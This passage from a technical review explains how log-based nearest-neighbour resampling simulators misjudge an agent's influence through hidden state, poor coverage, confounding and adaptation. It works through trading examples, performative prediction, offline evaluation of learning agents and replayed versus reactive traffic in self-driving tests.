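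If successive logged orders are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5, the expected order before a one-unit sale is a sale of 0.5 units, and the simulator gives a price change of −1.25 per step. This overstates the fall in the first step, where the true change is −1, and understates it in the other nine, where it is −1.5. The simulated total of −12.5 is closer to the true −14.5 than the independent log's −10, but only because the logged sellers, like the agent, had often been selling a moment earlier. For an agent that alternates between selling and buying one unit, the correlated log gives a worse answer than the independent one. After the first step, each of its orders moves the price by only 0.5, because the delayed effect of the previous order partly cancels the effect of the new one. The simulator gives 1.25 with the correlated log and would give 1 with the independent log. The amount of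 delayed influence the simulator captures therefore depends on how closely the agent's trading pattern resembles that of the logged traders.

Real order flow is correlated. *A unified theory of order flow, market impact, and volatility* (2026) describes signed orders as having long memory, which researchers commonly attribute to traders splitting large orders into many small ones. If a simulated agent splits a large order in this way, the simulation will therefore include some of the order's delayed impact by accident.

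Adding the previous order to the state fixes this if the log contains the necessary sequences. For the first step, the simulator looks for sales of one unit that followed no order, and finds an average price change of −1. For each later step, it looks for sales of one unit that followed another sale of one unit, and finds an average change of −1.5. The total is −14.5, which is correct.

Meeting that proviso can take a lot of data. Suppose logged orders are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of one third, which puts the agent's order three standard deviations from the mean. A million logged orders would include about 3,000 between 0.9 and 1.1, but only about nine of those would directly follow another order in that range. If successive orders had a correlation of 0.5, about 180 would. Each further step of history that has to match leaves fewer matches.

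How much history a simulator needs depends on how long past actions keep affecting the environment. In the trading example, one previous order is enough. Hu and Wager (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, consider harder cases, such as a phone app that prompts people to exercise. A person's mood carries over from one hour to the next and affects how they respond, but the app doesn't record it. If frequent prompts irritate people, part of the agent's influence passes through their mood, and a resampler can't track that part. This can happen even if the logged prompts were sent at random, so it is a separate problem from confounding.

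Hu and Wager study an estimator that reweights the data using only the last few actions, reasoning that the effects of older ones have mostly faded. With $n$ people observed for $T$ steps each and a fully recorded state, the error of good estimators can shrink as $1/\sqrt{nT}$. Hu and Wager prove that no method can guarantee this rate when part of the state is hidden. The error still shrinks as a power of $nT$, but the power is smaller when the effects of the past fade slowly or when the target policy differs more from the behaviour policy. The problem is far harder if every past action can matter for ever, because the difficulty then grows exponentially with $T$. Their result is for reweighting, but resampling involves the same trade-off, since matching on a longer history leaves out less of the agent's influence but finds fewer matches.

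Giegrich and colleagues note that the state in their order-book simulator could also include a summary of past books, or outside events such as trades in a related derivative. A tester would then have to decide how far back the summary should go, and may not be able to work that out from the log.

Fujiwara, Sato and Kanazawa (2026), in *Is price-impact decay statistically identifiable by propagator estimation?*, examine the standard way of measuring how long an order's effect on the price lasts. The propagator model treats the price as a sum of the effects of past orders, each weighted by its age. Researchers estimate the weights from the average price response to an order and the correlation between orders, and they usually find that the effect fades slowly to nothing. The paper proves that the method gives this result whether or not the effect really fades. The proof assumes long memory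 in order flow, a price that spreads out like a random walk over long periods, and some regularity in the measured response. If the correlation between orders $\tau$ steps apart falls as $\tau^{-a}$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, the estimated effect fades roughly as $\tau^{-(1-a)/2}$, an exponent that depends only on the order correlation.

They confirmed this in a simulated market where price impact is permanent by construction and the later pieces of a large order move the price less than the first ones. The propagator model gives every order the same initial effect, so even with unlimited data it can only fit this pattern by making earlier effects fade. The proof concerns the distant tail of the effect, so a tester may still be able to measure the first few lags. The method recovers the right weights if the propagator model is true, but a tester who doesn't know that it is true can't use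 a fading estimate to justify dropping old orders from the state.

### When the nearest case is a milder one

Suppose that nobody in the log sold more than 0.4 units in a step. The agent sells 1, so the nearest logged orders are sales of 0.4. The simulator returns their price changes, which average −0.4 if orders are independent, giving a total of −4. Adding the previous order to the state only brings the total to −5.8, or 40% of the true value, because the simulator then reproduces the full influence of an agent that sells 0.4.

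More data helps only if large orders occur at least occasionally. If the log holds 1,000 independent Gaussian orders with a standard deviation of one third, hardly any exceed 1. With $K = 20$, the 20 orders nearest to 1 are therefore essentially the 20 largest. They average about 0.8, so the estimated total is about −8. With a million orders, the 20 nearest all lie within a thousandth of 1, and the estimate reaches the −10 that matching on the current order can give. If an exchange or a risk department had capped orders at 0.4, the estimate would be −4 even with a million records.

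Poor coverage also affects the states that follow. After a sale of 0.4, the recorded next state is a market that has absorbed a small order, and the simulation continues from there. If the agent would have emptied the order book over several steps, the simulated book keeps refilling and returning towards ordinary conditions, because each step uses a book recorded after someone made a smaller trade.

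This pull towards the middle of the data exists even without an agent, because most of the neighbours of a point near the edge lie on its inner side. In the futures-market simulator, Giegrich and colleagues found that both the average and the 95th percentile of the distance between a simulated book and its match fell over 60 steps. They suggest that random starting points include more unusual books, while nearest-neighbour selection favours central ones. They add that closer matches should mean less bias in the later steps.

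That is reasonable for an undisturbed market. But when an agent pushes the market into unusual states, a short matching distance late in a path may only mean that the simulation has returned to states with plentiful data. A tester should look at the distance when the agent acts, before the path recovers. In the capped log that distance is 0.6 at every step, which anyone who checks will notice. Matching distance does not reveal hidden state or confounding, because the simulator can find perfect matches on everything the log records.

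### Confounding can exaggerate the influence

So far the simulator has understated the agent's total influence, but confounding can make it overstate that influence. Suppose the logged traders learn of bad news before it reaches the price, and sell partly for that reason. Let $n_t$ be the size of the bad news, with mean zero, and let the price fall by an extra $n_t$ whether or not anyone trades. Each logged order, measured in units sold, is $n_t$ plus an unrelated component of equal variance, both Gaussian and independent over time. A logged sale of one unit then comes with bad news of size 0.5 on average.

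The agent sells on a fixed schedule and has no access to the news, so its true influence is still −14.5. The simulator matches its orders to those of informed sellers and gives −1.5 per step, or −15 in total. This is close to the true value only because two errors nearly cancel. The simulator misses 4.5 of the agent's delayed impact, and it attributes to the agent a fall of 5 that was caused by news. If the tester corrects the hidden-state error by adding the previous order to the matching state, the estimate moves to −19.5, much further from the true value. A simulated total that agrees with a measured one is therefore weak evidence that the simulator models the mechanism correctly.

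Confounding can also hide influence. If the logged sellers had been dealers meeting a wave of unrecorded buying, their sales would have coincided with upward pressure on the price. With the same proportions as before, matching on the current order would give −0.5 per step and a total of −5.

Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, measured these effects in a simulated market where hidden informed trading influences both visible order flow and the price. They fitted the usual regression of price on order flow and compared its estimate with the true effect of a sustained order. When the hidden information had no direct effect on the price, the regression understated the true effect by about 43%, because logged flow fluctuates while a sustained order has time to build up its full effect. This is the same kind of error as getting −10 instead of −14.5.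 As they strengthened the link between information and price, the estimate rose linearly until it was about 68% too high. Their market is linear with Gaussian noise, so averaging the prices recorded at similar order flow would converge to the same wrong answers as the regression.

Thumm and Chen note that data from such a market do not identify the true effect unless they include an instrument, a variable that shifts orders and affects the price only through them. More records don't change this. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) assume a limit on how strongly the hidden information could have influenced the logged actions and calculate the range of policy values that remain possible. With more confounded data, their estimate converges to that range, not to a single value.

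Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem either. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019) explains that a tester who lacks part of what the behaviour policy observed can't compute the right weights, so the standard estimate is biased.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes sepsis patients whose undiagnosed heart failure delays the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. These patients would probably do worse than others even with prompt treatment. A resampler that matches on recorded vital signs would count some of the harm from heart failure as harm from the delay, and so overstate what an agent could achieve by prescribing early.

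Namkoong and colleagues show that when hidden information can affect every decision, even slight confounding of each one can bias an evaluation by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. For example, if confounding can distort each decision's importance weight by 10%, ten decisions can distort an episode's weight by a factor of 2.6. The errors in the trading example add rather than multiply, because the price effects are additive and the state doesn't feed back into the agent's choices. The problem is also smaller if only one decision is confounded. In the sepsis example, Namkoong and colleagues assume that the first decision about antibiotics depends on unrecorded factors, while later care follows protocols based on recorded measurements. Under that assumption, they obtain ranges narrow enough to help compare treatment policies.

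Computer-network logs have a related problem. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) shows that the speeds in a video-streaming trace depend partly on the algorithm that was choosing the video quality.

### Adaptation, and data that depend on the agent

Adaptation changes how others respond to the same actions. Suppose that traders eventually notice a seller who always comes back for ten steps, and become less willing to buy from it. The immediate effect of a sale rises from 1 to 1.4, and the true total falls from −14.5 to −18.5. Suppose also that in a second market, traders never notice. Before the agent arrives, the two markets produce logs with identical statistics, so any calculation on the log gives the same answer for both. Since the true totals differ by 4, that answer must be wrong by at least 2 in one of the markets. Traders might instead welcome a predictable seller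 and compete to buy, which would bring the true total closer to zero than −14.5, and the log would not show that either.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of data that depend on the deployed model. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, for instance, which makes default more likely. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. The distribution map $D$ is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

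$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$$

for every pair of models, where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. A value of zero means that deployment changes nothing, which is the usual assumption in machine learning. A small value means that similar models lead to similar data.

In these terms, a log from before deployment is a sample from $D(\theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ is whatever was in use at the time. The tester wants to know about $D(\theta_1)$, the distribution of data under the new agent. A longer log gives a more precise estimate of $D(\theta_0)$ but still doesn't determine $D(\theta_1)$. The tester could bound the difference between the two if they knew $\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon$ measures how the data change between deployments, so they can't estimate it from only one.

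Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculate the extra error when a forecasting model is fitted to data collected under one deployed predictor and used after a different predictor has replaced it. In their simple case, each person's outcome is a function of their features plus $\alpha$ times the prediction they received. With squared loss, the extra error is $\alpha^2$ times the average squared difference between the two predictors' outputs. It is zero only if predictions have no effect or the two predictors agree.

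Logging the predictions isn't enough. If the old predictor was deterministic, everyone with the same features received the same prediction, so the effect of the prediction can't be separated from that of the features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, in general, the prediction's effect is unidentifiable in this case. Randomised predictions make it identifiable, as long as the old predictor sometimes made the predictions that the new one will. They also show that some structural assumptions can replace randomisation. For example, if the predictions are discrete classes and outcomes otherwise vary smoothly with the features, a jump in outcomes at the boundary between classes reveals the effect.

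These results assume that people respond only to the prediction made about them, but traders who work out an agent's strategy respond to its whole policy. Randomising individual orders under the old policy would let a tester measure the effect of an order, but not what traders will do once they have learned to expect the new agent. To predict that, the tester needs data from at least one deployment that traders have had time to learn about, or a separate model of how they learn.

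### What retraining can achieve

People often respond to shifting data by repeatedly deploying a model, collecting new data and retraining. Perdomo and colleagues study where this leads and distinguish two possible goals. A stable model is the best one for the data that arise under its own deployment, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data that its own deployment would create.

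In their coin example, the stable and optimal models differ. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the coin comes up heads with probability $\tfrac12 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)X$. The model predicts this probability as $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, so a more confident model makes the coin more lopsided. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 0.2, fitting the model to data from before deployment gives $\theta = 0.2$. Retraining then gives 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually settles at the stable value of 0.25. The optimal value, 0.333, overstates how lopsided the coin is, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The average squared error is 0.1833 for the optimal model, compared with 0.1875 for the stable one.

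Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

where $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss function and $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. Each round shrinks the distance to the stable model by a factor of at least $\gamma/(\varepsilon\beta)$. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), an overview of the field, explains that the improvement from each refit has to outweigh the shift that deploying it causes. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is always 1 when $\theta$ is below one half and always 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 for ever, and no stable model exists.

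For a resampler, retraining means rebuilding the simulator from a fresh log after each deployment. If the process converges and coverage is good, no other candidate scores better in the simulator than the agent already in use. But the log now records people who have adapted to that agent, so the simulator scores every other candidate on how those people would respond before adapting to it, and a better agent may go unnoticed. Perdomo and colleagues show that when the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too steeply with the data, the stable and optimal models lie within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, so retraining is a good approximation if others adapt only weakly.

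*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to sequential decisions, where the deployed policy can change both the rewards and the transitions between states. Its smallest example has one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the policy chooses $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. Always choosing $b$ is stable and gives an average reward of 0.5 per step. Choosing $a$ with probability $\tfrac14$ raises the reward for $b$ enough to bring the average to $0.5 + \varepsilon/8$. A log from the stable policy would never show this, because under that policy both actions appear to have the same reward.

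Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the environment responds smoothly to the policy and the learner adds a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The required strength is

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\delta)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $\delta$ is the discount factor, and $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, $\lambda$ would have to be about two million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, such a penalty would swamp them, and the policy would hardly depend on the rewards at all. Like the error bound for the 2010 resampler, the condition is sufficient and probably far from necessary.

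Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its own previous condition as well as on the current policy, so it adapts over several rounds. A log collected soon after deployment would then record only part of the adaptation. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that earlier extensions all target stable policies, which can be suboptimal, and aims for the optimal policy directly.

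Two papers from 2026 drop the assumption that the environment responds smoothly. One of them, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, notes that a single stable model may not exist, and that even when one does, finding it can be intractable once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\gamma/\beta$. But a learner that draws its model at random from a suitable mixture can achieve stability on average, no matter how abruptly people respond.

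Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, finds that this holds only in a weaker form for sequential decisions. A mixture of policies can always become locally stable, meaning that no change of action looks worthwhile when states are weighted by how often the deployed policies visit them. Global stability compares the mixture with other policies, which may visit quite different states. Mandal constructs a case in which a mixture is exactly locally stable but every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount. To get close to global stability, Mandal assumes a limit on how much the transition rules can differ between policies. Even then, a learner with only trajectories from its own deployments cannot in general remove an error proportional to that limit. Repeated deployment can therefore bring adaptation into the log and still leave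 a coverage problem, because the new data come from the states that the deployed policies visit.

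## Experiments in which the true answer is known

A tester who has written the environment can measure a resampler's error directly. They generate a log with one policy, use the resampler to estimate from that log how a different policy would do, and then run the second policy in the environment enough times to find its true value. They also know which parts of the environment respond to the agent, which nobody can tell from a real log.

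### A system with one state variable

Fonteneau and colleagues tried their 2010 method on a system with the dynamics and reward

$$x_{t+1} = \sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}(x_t+u_t+w_t)\Big), \qquad r_t = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(x_t^2+u_t^2)/2} + w_t,$$

where the disturbance $w_t$ is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05. The state and the action both lie between −1 and 1. A run starts at −0.5 and lasts 15 steps, and the policy under test is $u = -x/2$. Rewards are highest when the state and the action are both near zero.

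The agent has a lot of influence here. If it did nothing, the state would move from −0.5 to about −0.71, then −0.90, and on towards −1. Under the policy, the state moves to −0.38, then −0.30, and eventually fluctuates around zero. The formulas give a total reward of about 1.5 for doing nothing and about 2.3 for the policy, so a simulator that ignored the action would be off by roughly a third.

Fonteneau and colleagues built logs of ten sizes, from 100 to 10,000 transitions, with the state-action pairs on an even grid. At each size they drew 50 logs with fresh disturbances and rebuilt ten paths from each. The estimates closed in on the true value as the logs grew, and with large logs they behaved much like ten runs of the real system. Ten real runs are themselves a little noisy. The total reward of a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so an average of ten has a standard error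 of nearly 0.04. (The smallest log doesn't meet the method's own requirement, because ten paths of 15 steps need 150 unused transitions and it holds 100.)

With the log fixed at 10,000 transitions, the bias started small and grew as the number of paths rose from 1 to 100. Past a certain point, extra paths made the estimate worse, while extra runs of the real system kept improving it. A hundred paths use only 15% of the log, but the policy spends most of its time near zero, so the transitions there run out first.

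The even grid gives the log better coverage than real operators would provide, since it includes every kind of action in every kind of state.

### Three control problems

Giegrich and colleagues tested the 2023 version on three problems, with logs made of whole episodes.

| | Linear regulator | Trade execution | Bin packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Position and velocity | Price and unsold inventory | Number of bins at each of nine fill levels, and the next item |
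| Action | A push of any size | A price quote | The bin that receives the item |
| Steps | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Behaviour policy | Linear rule with random coefficients | Random quote | Random choice among feasible bins |
| Target policy | Optimal linear rule | Optimal quote for the time and inventory | Sum-of-squares heuristic |
| What responds to the agent | Position and velocity | Sales | Fill levels and the size of arriving items |

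In the linear regulator, the agent pushes an object towards a target position. The velocity changes by the size of the push, the position changes by the velocity, and each also receives random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The penalty at each step is the squared position plus half the squared push. The behaviour policy pushes against the current position and velocity, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 for position and between 1 and 2 for velocity, both redrawn at every step. The target policy is the optimal rule, which has coefficients of about 0.59 and 1.41. Its push is therefore always inside the range from which the behaviour policy draws, and usually near the middle.

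In the execution problem, the agent has three units to sell at a price of around 30. At each step it offers one unit at a mark-up $\delta$ over the mid-price (the point halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell). If a buyer arrives, the unit sells with probability $e^{-100\delta}$, which is 37% for a mark-up of 0.01 but only 2% for 0.04. The logged mark-ups are random, between −0.01 and 0.04. With the paper's parameters, the optimal mark-up at the start is about 0.017 with three units to sell, and would be 0.028 with one.

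The mid-price follows a random walk that the agent can't affect. The agent's quotes affect only its sales, and through them its inventory and revenue. A charge of $0.1Q^2$ on any inventory $Q$ left at the end stands in for market impact, but it is a fixed formula applied by the tester. For the price itself, plain replay would work as well as resampling. The experiment tests whether a resampler can learn from a log how often quotes succeed, but not whether the method reproduces a price that moves because the agent traded.

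In the bin packing experiment, how well the agent packs affects the sizes of later items. Items of size 1 to 9 arrive one at a time, and the agent must put each into an open bin with enough room or start a new bin of size 10. The aim is to leave little unused space. The size of the next item depends on the average free space in the open bins, as might happen if a separate system set prices according to free capacity. Sizes are drawn from a truncated Poisson distribution, with parameter 2 when the open bins have 2 units free on average and parameter 6 when they have 6. The paper's main text describes this relationship as negative, but the rule in the appendix makes it positive.

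Giegrich and colleagues apply the action before the lookup, as in their market simulator. Here, they do this by adding the new item to the bin counts. This works because the response depends only on the free space, which the counts fully determine.

Each test compares the resampler with seven alternatives:

- two forms of weighted importance sampling, which reweight either whole episodes or single decisions
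- a doubly robust estimator, which combines such weights with a fitted value function
- the 2010 nearest-neighbour method
- fitted Q-evaluation with a linear-quadratic formula (it estimates the expected future reward of each state-action pair by repeated regression)
- fitted Q-evaluation with nearest neighbours
- the plain average of the rewards in the log.

Giegrich and colleagues repeated the regulator test 100 times at each log size and the other two 30 times. They took the true values from a million simulated episodes of the target policy, or 50,000 for bin packing. They plot the errors without tabulating them, so readers can mainly compare the methods by rank. The resampler's median squared error fell as the log grew in all three problems. It was always lower than those of the two importance-sampling estimators and the plain average, and mostly lower than or similar to those of the other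 methods. The spread of the resampler's estimates shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it would with real runs. The resampler also ran faster than the 2010 method, about ten times faster on medium-sized logs.

The exception was the regulator, where fitted Q-evaluation with a linear-quadratic formula did better than resampling. The true value function in that problem is exactly linear-quadratic, so the regression had only a few coefficients to estimate, while the resampling estimate relied entirely on nearby cases. A tester who knows the right form is better off using it, but in most real applications nobody knows it, and the other two problems are closer to those applications.

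The wins over importance sampling are less impressive than they sound. The target policy in the regulator and execution problems is deterministic, so Giegrich and colleagues had to add a little artificial noise to it before they could calculate importance weights. The 2010 method and fitted Q-evaluation are fairer comparisons.

Knowing the true answer also helped in choosing $K$. In the first two problems, $K$ is the fourth root of the number of episodes, which gives 10 neighbours for 10,000 episodes. In bin packing it is 5, or 7 for the largest log, because those values gave the best results. The number of neighbours in the competing regression was tuned in the same way. Someone with a real log has no true value to tune against, and will probably do somewhat worse.

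### Agents that learn during the test

A learning agent is harder to evaluate than a fixed policy because its later behaviour depends on the outcomes it has already received. In *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2016), Mandel, Liu and colleagues point out that training the agent on 70% of the log and testing the result on the rest would not show how it would perform in deployment, where it would have explored in its own way and collected different data. They built three evaluators that let the agent act, feed it recorded outcomes one at a time, and stop when the log can't supply the next one.

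The queue evaluator files recorded transitions by exact state and action, hands out each one once, and stops when the agent needs one from an empty queue. A more economical version files them by state alone and uses rejection sampling. It takes the next recorded transition from the current state $s$, with action $a$, and accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{M\,\pi_b(a \mid s)}, \qquad M = \max_{a'}\frac{\pi(a' \mid s)}{\pi_b(a' \mid s)},$$

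where $\pi$ is the agent's current policy and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy. Suppose a fair coin chose the heater setting in the log of the heated room, and the agent now wants to heat with probability 0.8. Then $M = 1.6$, and the evaluator accepts every heated entry it draws and one in four of the unheated ones. Of the accepted entries, 80% are heated, as the agent intended. The agent learns from the accepted transition, its policy changes, and the evaluator recalculates the probabilities for the next step.

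The third evaluator accepts or rejects whole episodes, using the product of the probability ratios over all their steps. It doesn't require knowledge of the state. An accepted episode actually happened as a whole, so it includes any effects that earlier actions had through hidden state, such as a phone user's growing irritation with frequent prompts. But matches become rare as episodes get longer. If each action in a ten-step log was chosen by a coin toss, and the agent has one definite choice at each step, only one episode in 1,024 will match the agent's choices throughout.

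When their assumptions hold, all three evaluators give the agent outcomes with exactly the distribution it would have met in the real environment. The two that work state by state require the recorded state to be complete, and the two that use rejection require the behaviour policy's probabilities. A nearest-neighbour resampler that reuses transitions could mislead a learning agent, because the agent may see the same lucky outcome several times and treat each repeat as new evidence.

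Mandel and colleagues explain why dropping a failed episode and starting another biases the test, even though it may look less wasteful than stopping early. Suppose an agent reaches state A half the time and state B half the time, and the log contains very few cases of the agent's preferred action in A. If the tester restarts after every failure, nearly all the surviving episodes go through B, and the agent learns as if A were rare.

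Even with early stopping, averaging over the runs that reach a given step can be misleading. In another of their examples, the behaviour policy chose one action 99% of the time, while the agent chooses it half the time. Runs in which the agent picks the common action are far more likely to continue, so if that action also leads to higher rewards, the average reward at the next step is too high. The whole-episode evaluator avoids this bias if $M$ stays fixed, but it then accepts hardly any episodes unless they are short.

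Mandel and colleagues checked accuracy on SixArms, a small artificial problem with seven states and six actions. They simulated a learning algorithm from logs of 100 episodes and compared its reward with the average of 1,000 runs in the true environment. A model fitted to the same logs started out accurate but soon made the algorithm appear to learn much faster than it did. The state-by-state rejection evaluator was much more accurate and stopped when its data ran out.

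They also used records of 11,550 players of *Treefrog Treasure*, an educational game about fractions. The true answer was unknown, so they measured only how many players each evaluator could simulate. With four decisions per player and an agent that randomised among ten candidate policies, the whole-episode evaluator simulated 261 players on average, about 2% of the number in the log, and the state-by-state evaluator simulated 174. On RiverSwim, an artificial problem with only six states but 20-step episodes, the state-by-state evaluator lasted longer, and the whole-episode evaluator accepted just a few of 10,000 episodes.

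In *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and colleagues tried to make such logs last longer by grouping observations that amount to the same state. Their test environment is a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent walks to the opposite corner. In the harder version, the agent sees only a random point within its current cell, so observations never repeat and exact matching is impossible. They trained a neural network on a million logged transitions to identify which observations to treat as equivalent. They then used state-by-state rejection to simulate PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared its simulated progress with its progress in the real grid.

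| How the simulator picks the next transition | Median length (epochs of 5,000 steps) | Error in the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| By true cell and action | 17 | 0.173 |
| By learned group and action | 16 | 0.203 |
| By cell, ignoring the agent's action | 50 | 1.148 |
| By action, ignoring the cell | 50 | 1.221 |
| At random | 50 | 1.514 |

The row for the simulation that ignores the action is the most useful for judging the agent's influence. That simulation matches the agent's situation, but the agent's choices have no effect on what happens next. Its error is more than six times that of the best simulation. The ratio is only approximate, because the simulations differ in length and Tang and colleagues warn that errors are comparable only over equal lengths. Still, it shows how badly a simulator can do when it leaves out the agent's influence, even if it matches the situation.

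The learned grouping did almost as well as the true cells, although it found only 20 groups for 25 cells. It merged some cells that aren't neighbours, so simulated agents occasionally jumped across the grid. A low error in the learning curve therefore doesn't mean that individual trajectories are realistic.

The paper's last experiment adds a clock to the observation, a counter that goes up by one at each step and returns to zero after 31. The agent's actions don't affect it. Grouping by cell alone gave longer simulations, but the clock no longer advanced in order and could jump from 1 to 20. Because the simulated learner could see the clock, it no longer learned as the real one did. Keeping a separate queue for the clock and recombining the two parts fixed this, but the method assumes that the tester already knows which part of the observation is exogenous and how to calculate the reward.

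### Recorded and reactive traffic in driving tests

Self-driving researchers make a similar comparison on a larger scale. They score a planner (the program that decides where the car goes) on recorded traffic, then check whether that score agrees with its score in a simulator where the other vehicles react. Most of them use nuPlan, a simulator built from real drives that offers both kinds of traffic. Its reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead.

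The choice between replayed and reactive traffic can change a score a good deal. *CaRL* (2025) reports nuPlan scores out of 100 for several planners in both settings. Diffusion Planner, which learned from recorded drives, scored 90 in replayed traffic and 83 in reactive traffic. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored over 92 in both. The recorded human drive fell from 93.5 in replayed traffic to 80.3 in reactive traffic, and its collision score fell from 98.8 to 85.6. The human driving was the same in both settings, but the replayed human car can't respond when simulated vehicles leave their recorded paths, just as replayed traffic can't respond to a planner.

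Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, studied collisions in reconstructed street scenes with four planners and found that replayed traffic produces too many collisions overall but too few of those that the planner itself causes. A recorded car will drive into a planner that has stopped where the original driver kept going, and that collision is an artefact of the replay. Because the two errors have opposite signs, a replay could produce a realistic total number of collisions and still misrepresent how safely the planner drives.

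The reactive vehicles used by Li and colleagues are only slightly freer than recorded ones. Each follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, brakes, and later returns to its original timetable. Li and colleagues also mark each simulated moment as trustworthy or not, according to how far the tested car has strayed from the recorded route. This resembles a resampler's cut-off on matching distance, but it concerns the quality of the camera images, not whether the other drivers respond realistically.

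The closest relative of nearest-neighbour resampling comes from Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Their method scores a planner in two stages of four seconds each. The planner first plans from a real recorded scene. It then plans again from a set of artificial scenes that the researchers rendered in advance, with the car shifted by up to two metres to either side and by various distances along the road. The second score is a weighted average in which scenes close to where the planner's first plan ended count most:

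$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the starting point of scene $i$ and $\hat{x}$ is the end of the first plan. As in a resampler, the planner's action decides which stored situations matter next.

Cao and colleagues compared these scores with eight-second runs in nuPlan's reactive traffic for 83 planners, using 244 real scenes and 4,164 artificial ones. The correlation was 0.89 ($R^2 = 0.8$), against 0.83 ($R^2 = 0.7$) for scoring in a single stage. A common older measure, how far a plan departs from the human driver's route, had almost no correlation with the reactive score. Giving more weight to the nearest scenes improved the agreement.

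The 0.89 supports using nearby stored situations in place of a continuous simulation, with about a sixth as many interactions. It doesn't measure the share of the planner's influence that recorded data can reproduce, because the surrounding vehicles in both stages react according to the Intelligent Driver Model, the same rule that nuPlan uses. The researchers thus added the response to both sides of the comparison, and the log didn't have to supply it.

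An earlier comparison also suggests that such correlations are insensitive to the agent's influence. *NAVSIM* (2024) scored planners in traffic that does not react to them and compared these scores with scores from full simulations. Switching the full simulations from replayed to reactive vehicles had little effect on the correlation, possibly because the two tasks are about equally difficult. A ranking across dozens of planners depends largely on whether they stay on the road and make progress, and other drivers' responses may matter in only a minority of scenes.

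The reactive simulator is itself a model of how people drive. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces nuPlan's rule-based vehicles with ones that learned their behaviour from data, and reports that they are more realistic and varied. A planner's agreement with "reactive traffic" can therefore change when the traffic model improves, even if the planner and the roads stay the same.

### Influence as a design choice

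In all these experiments, someone decided how the environment would respond to the agent. Fonteneau et al. and Giegrich et al. chose systems in which the recorded state is complete, the logged actions are random given that state, and nobody adapts to a new policy. Their results are good evidence about the errors that come from a finite log and imperfect matches, but they don't show how large other errors will be in a real market or clinic.

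Giegrich and colleagues assume that the agent's sales don't move the mid-price, and a small change to their execution problem shows how much this assumption matters. If each sale lowered the mid-price by 0.05 and the agent sold its three units one after another, the second would fetch 0.05 less and the third 0.10 less, a total loss of 0.15. The optimal mark-ups add at most about 0.07 in total, so the agent would lose more to market impact than it gains from them. The resampler would reproduce a price fall that occurred in the same step as the sale but miss much of a delayed one, because the state doesn't include the time of the last sale. The size and delay of the effect in a real market have to come from evidence about that market.

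## A futures market rebuilt from its own records

The most developed use of nearest-neighbour resampling on a real system is the order-book simulator that Giegrich and colleagues built in 2024 from the records of an interest-rate futures market and revised in July 2025. The simulated market looks much like the real one when no outside orders are added. When the researchers added simulated sell orders, the price fell in a way they consider realistic. There is good evidence that the undisturbed market resembles the real one, but the price response is harder to judge because nobody placed real orders to check it.

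### The market and its records

A limit order book holds limit orders, which are offers to buy or sell a quantity at a stated price. Each order stays in the book until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it. The best bid is the highest price anyone offers to pay, and the best ask is the lowest price anyone offers to accept. A market order trades immediately against the best offers on the other side. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks.

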